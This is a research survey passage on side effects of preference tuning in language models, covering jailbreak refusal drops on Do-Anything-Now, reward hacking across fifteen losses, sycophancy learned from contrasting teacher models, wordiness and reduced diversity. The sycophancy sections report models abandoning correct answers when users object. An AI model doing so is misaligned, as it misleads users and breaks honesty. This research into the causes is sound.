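The Tülu 3 suite has no unseen safety test, but the scores on its six development tests show where DPO made the models less safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the smaller model's refusal rate fell only from 98.4% to 94.4% during DPO. On Do-Anything-Now, which wraps such requests in jailbreak prompts, it fell from 88.3% to 69.7%, then to 62.0% after RLVR. The larger model's refusal rate on Do-Anything-Now fell from 93.7% to 69.0% during DPO.

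Scores on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look unsafe, rose by 2.0 and 3.8 points during DPO. The models had probably become more willing to comply in general, which helps with harmless questions but hurts with disguised harmful ones. Geng and colleagues saw safety fall with four other sets of answers to the same prompts, so the particular answers are unlikely to be the cause. The prompts or preference tuning itself could still be responsible.

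### Fifteen losses outside chat

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, compared fifteen preference losses on chat benchmarks and on eight other tests. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model gets better at the training objective and worse at what the objective is meant to represent. Part of their explanation is that a bad answer can look good by luck if it appears in only one comparison in the dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is one point lower than its rival's still wins about 27% of the time.

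They prove that this can happen in a toy problem with three possible answers. With a probability of at least about 10%, DPO, IPO and SimPO all end up well short of the best available policy, however large the dataset is and even if they stay close to the reference model.

Their own loss, POWER, scores answers by average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. It replaces SimPO's fixed margin with one that depends on the lengths of the answers, and it adds an imitation term with weight η:

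loss = −log σ(β · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]) − η · β · log π(chosen) / |chosen|, where s(y) = (log π(y) + 1) / |y|

A second version, POWER-DL, also adjusts the preference labels during training, so that pairs with little support in the data have less influence.

In the set-up closest to Zephyr's, Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama 3 8B on UltraChat and then about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For each loss, they searched over settings and chose the model that best ranked a set of validation pairs, so they did not use the benchmarks to select models. The table gives scores for the SFT checkpoint and eight of the losses on chat, the average of the eight other tests, and four of those tests individually.

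| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (% wins) | Average of eight | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 4.8 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 52.1 | 75.9 |
| DPO | 22.5 | 59.7 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| DPO with an NLL term | 19.1 | 59.5 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 | 75.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 21.1 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 49.3 | 62.3 | 75.3 |
| χPO | 13.2 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 57.9 | 75.3 |
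| SLiC-HF | 19.4 | 57.1 | 49.4 | 42.3 | 60.2 | 75.6 |
| IPO | 10.6 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 39.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 |
| ORPO | 23.2 | 60.2 | 48.9 | 56.1 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| POWER | 23.7 | 58.9 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 76.6 |

Conservative DPO assumes a small share of the labels is wrong. χPO penalises departures from the reference model more heavily than DPO, and SLiC-HF stops widening the gap in log-probability between two answers once the gap reaches a set size.

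The table leaves out SimPO, POWER-DL and a loss called ROPO because their published scores contain an error. SimPO's scores are identical to DPO's on seven of the eight tests, and POWER-DL's are identical to ROPO's on all eight. DPO's scores are similar to those of closely related methods, so they are probably genuine. POWER-DL's scores are more doubtful, and they include the gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 12.8 on TruthfulQA that Rashidinejad and Tian highlight.

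DPO improved the average by 4.6 points. Only Winogrande, a test of common sense, got worse, falling by about 1.4 points. TruthfulQA contributed the second-largest gain, after IFEval, but UltraFeedback contains some TruthfulQA questions. Without TruthfulQA, the average gain is 3.7 points, still a clear benefit outside chat.

The losses rank differently on chat than on the other tests. POWER has the highest chat score in the table but scores slightly below the SFT checkpoint on GSM8K. χPO gained much less on chat but has the second-highest GSM8K score. Adding an NLL term to DPO raised its GSM8K score and lowered its chat score, the same trade-off Meng and colleagues found with SimPO.

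Excluding the three doubtful losses, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and the eight-test average is about 0.78 across the other twelve. Much of this agreement comes from losses that barely changed the model's scores on any test. Also excluding the three with the smallest chat gains lowers the correlation to about 0.48. A chat benchmark is therefore useful for spotting a loss that has failed to train the model, but much less useful for choosing among those that work.

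### When the same loss helps and harms

Rashidinejad and Tian repeated the comparison with HelpSteer2, a smaller preference dataset that gave them about 7,000 pairs, and with an SFT checkpoint trained on different conversations. The effects on GSM8K often reversed:

| Loss | Change on GSM8K, UltraFeedback | Change on GSM8K, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +5.5 | −4.6 |
| ORPO | +1.6 | −21.5 |
| CPO | −7.1 | +7.1 |
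| IPO | −0.5 | +6.7 |

In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, ORPO had the best average score across eight tests when trained on UltraFeedback and the worst when trained on HelpSteer2, so a ranking from one dataset would have been a poor guide to the other. The preference pairs may not fully explain the reversal, because the two set-ups also used different SFT data and allowed different numbers of epochs, up to three for UltraFeedback and seven for HelpSteer2.

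On IFEval, all fifteen losses raised the score of the weak HelpSteer2 checkpoint, which began at 33.6. When Rashidinejad and Tian started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which began at 54.4, and trained it on its own answers to HelpSteer2 prompts, every loss lowered the score. The starting model and the preference pairs therefore determined whether tuning helped or harmed, and the loss affected only how much.

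Training settings may matter too. Meng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, but in their tests DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 7.6 points, whereas the other team measured a 5.5-point gain. Since the base model and datasets were the same, the most likely reasons for the difference are the training settings and how each team ran the test. Both teams still found that SimPO did worse than DPO on GSM8K.

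### Learning to give in from neutral pairs

Preference tuning can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to the training pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines one such case, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees. They used 1,000 questions that all 49 models answered correctly at first, so every change of answer was a mistake. The sycophancy rate is the percentage of answers that changed.

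The rate for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning, so almost all of the increase came from DPO.

The preference data contain almost nothing that looks like the cause. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In all 11, both answers complied and the chosen one was simply better written. Claude Sonnet 5 also rated how far each answer endorsed the user's opinion. About 6% did, with no meaningful difference between chosen and rejected answers. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so the visible content of the pairs should, if anything, have taught the model to resist.

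The sycophancy rate depended on the source of the answers. It was 38.1% after training only on the half of Olmo 3's preference pairs in which the larger model's answer was always chosen, Qwen3-32B's over Qwen3-0.6B's. Training only on the other half, in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models, produced a rate of 21.1%.

A test on Tülu 3 isolated the effect of the preference data. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint had a sycophancy rate of 11.4%, which its official DPO stage lowered to 7.0%. Training the same checkpoint on Olmo 3's preference data instead raised the rate to 28.6%. Keeping Tülu 3's own prompts and replacing only the answers with ones from the two Qwen models gave 27.0%. DPO's effect on sycophancy therefore depends on the data, and Olmo 3's prompts do not explain the increase.

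### How the gap between teachers carries a habit over

The proposed cause is the same contrast that makes delta learning work. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is:

reward(y) = ln[p(y | chosen model) / p(y | rejected model)]

This reward is high for anything the chosen model is more likely to write than the rejected one, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. As a rough measure of the pressure towards sycophancy, the researchers used the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' own sycophancy rates. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, with rates of 13.6% and 0.6%, it is about 3.1. Across 15 pairs of models, this measure accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Some of the pairs show how it works:

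| Chosen answers from (own rate) | Rejected answers from (own rate) | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
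| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

Qwen3-14B is rarely sycophantic, but training a student to prefer its answers over those of a model that almost never is made the student highly sycophantic. Llama 3.1 8B is sycophantic far more often, but preferring its answers had little effect when the rejected answers came from a model with a similar weakness. The student's rate of sycophancy could go well beyond that of either teacher, as the number of headings did in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

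Swapping the labels of the original Qwen pairs (last row) nearly eliminated the behaviour, but it is not a practical fix because the model also learned to prefer the worse answers. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it often failed to state an answer within the length limit.

The effect grew steadily with the amount of data. On random samples of the Qwen pairs, the rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 17.9% with 20,000, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. The model's ability to rank the pairs themselves improved along a very similar curve. This suggests that each pair contributes a little to the effect and that no small group of bad examples is responsible for it.

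### A narrower finding than agreement in general

The study's result depends on how the user objects. The 11 standard challenges don't suggest another answer, but the researchers also tried six that name a specific wrong option. On those six, Olmo 3's rate was already 97.5% after SFT, which left little room to rise, and it was 96.7% after DPO. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had more room, at 71.4%, but training on Olmo 3's preference data lowered its rate to 60.8%, almost the same as the official DPO checkpoint's 61.2%.

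This is consistent with the proposed cause, since Qwen3-32B gives way to a named wrong answer slightly less often than Qwen3-0.6B (54.0% against 59.1%). But it means the models became more willing to abandon an answer when told it was wrong, without becoming more willing to accept whatever the user claimed. Because every first answer in the test was correct, the test also did not measure whether the models became better at fixing real mistakes.

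### Other losses and possible remedies

To test whether the loss mattered, the researchers trained Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on the same preference data with six other objectives, and with ordinary SFT on the chosen answers. Some of the models often replied to the challenge without a readable answer, so their rates are less reliable.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Replies with no readable answer |
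|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| More SFT on chosen answers | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO, length-normalised | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect comes from contrasting two answers. Every loss that contrasts answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. The differences among these losses are weak evidence, because the researchers used recommended settings instead of tuning each loss, and ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's. Still, switching to another preference loss is unlikely to solve the problem.

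Filtering the data did not reduce sycophancy either. The researchers removed 60,000 pairs in which the difference between the two answers, measured in the model's internal activations, pointed in the same direction the model had moved during DPO. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

The researchers recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar sycophancy rates, in practice by having a judge select from a large pool. This fits Curci and colleagues' case for mixed pools, but they also note that pooling cannot remove a trait that better models tend to share. Larger models are often more sycophantic, which may be why even the judged half of Olmo 3's data raised the rate. It is also unclear whether the remedy would weaken performance in mathematics or code, where the Qwen pairs were so useful, because the study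 measured only sycophancy and MMLU accuracy. All its students had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Longer answers

Length is a more familiar habit that models learn from the pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that larger models write longer answers, so pairs made by the size rule favour length, and that models often learn this along with quality and become much wordier. The loss was already length-normalised, which suggests that the wordiness came from the data. The developers limited the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data, but not in the other parts, where a longer solution may well be better.

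### Less variety, more usable answers

Researchers have often found that preference tuning makes a model's answers more alike. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety is of little use if most of the answers are unusable, and propose a measure that counts only differences between good answers. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs without errors on every test input, and two valid programs count as different if their outputs differ.

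Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid, and those 10 all do different things. After preference tuning, 20 of 32 are valid, but they do only 14 different things. The valid programs are more repetitive than before, but a user who wants a range of working programs is better off.

Shypula and colleagues compared SFT and DPO checkpoints from Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, at the smaller and larger sizes of each. They also tested the models on 100 story prompts and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge quality and similarity. The table gives the change from SFT to DPO as an effect size, which is the difference in means divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 or more is large.

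| Measure | Code | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.51 (not significant) | +1.52 |
| Variety among good answers | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.96 |
| Variety of wording | −0.63 | +1.12 |
| Variety of meaning, ignoring quality | −1.52 | −1.61 |

For code, the last row comes from a model that compares the programs' text, so it may partly reflect style. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, they found more repetition from preference-tuned models than from SFT models, including when the preference-tuned models had a further reinforcement-learning stage. In stories, DPO widened the vocabulary but made the themes more alike, and quality rose enough to give a net gain in useful variety.

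These results combine four pairs of SFT and DPO checkpoints from two model families, so they do not show how much Tülu 3 alone changed. The two families used different preference data and different versions of DPO, and the comparison includes no other offline objective. The results therefore link the drop in variety to preference tuning in general, but do not show which objective would better avoid it.
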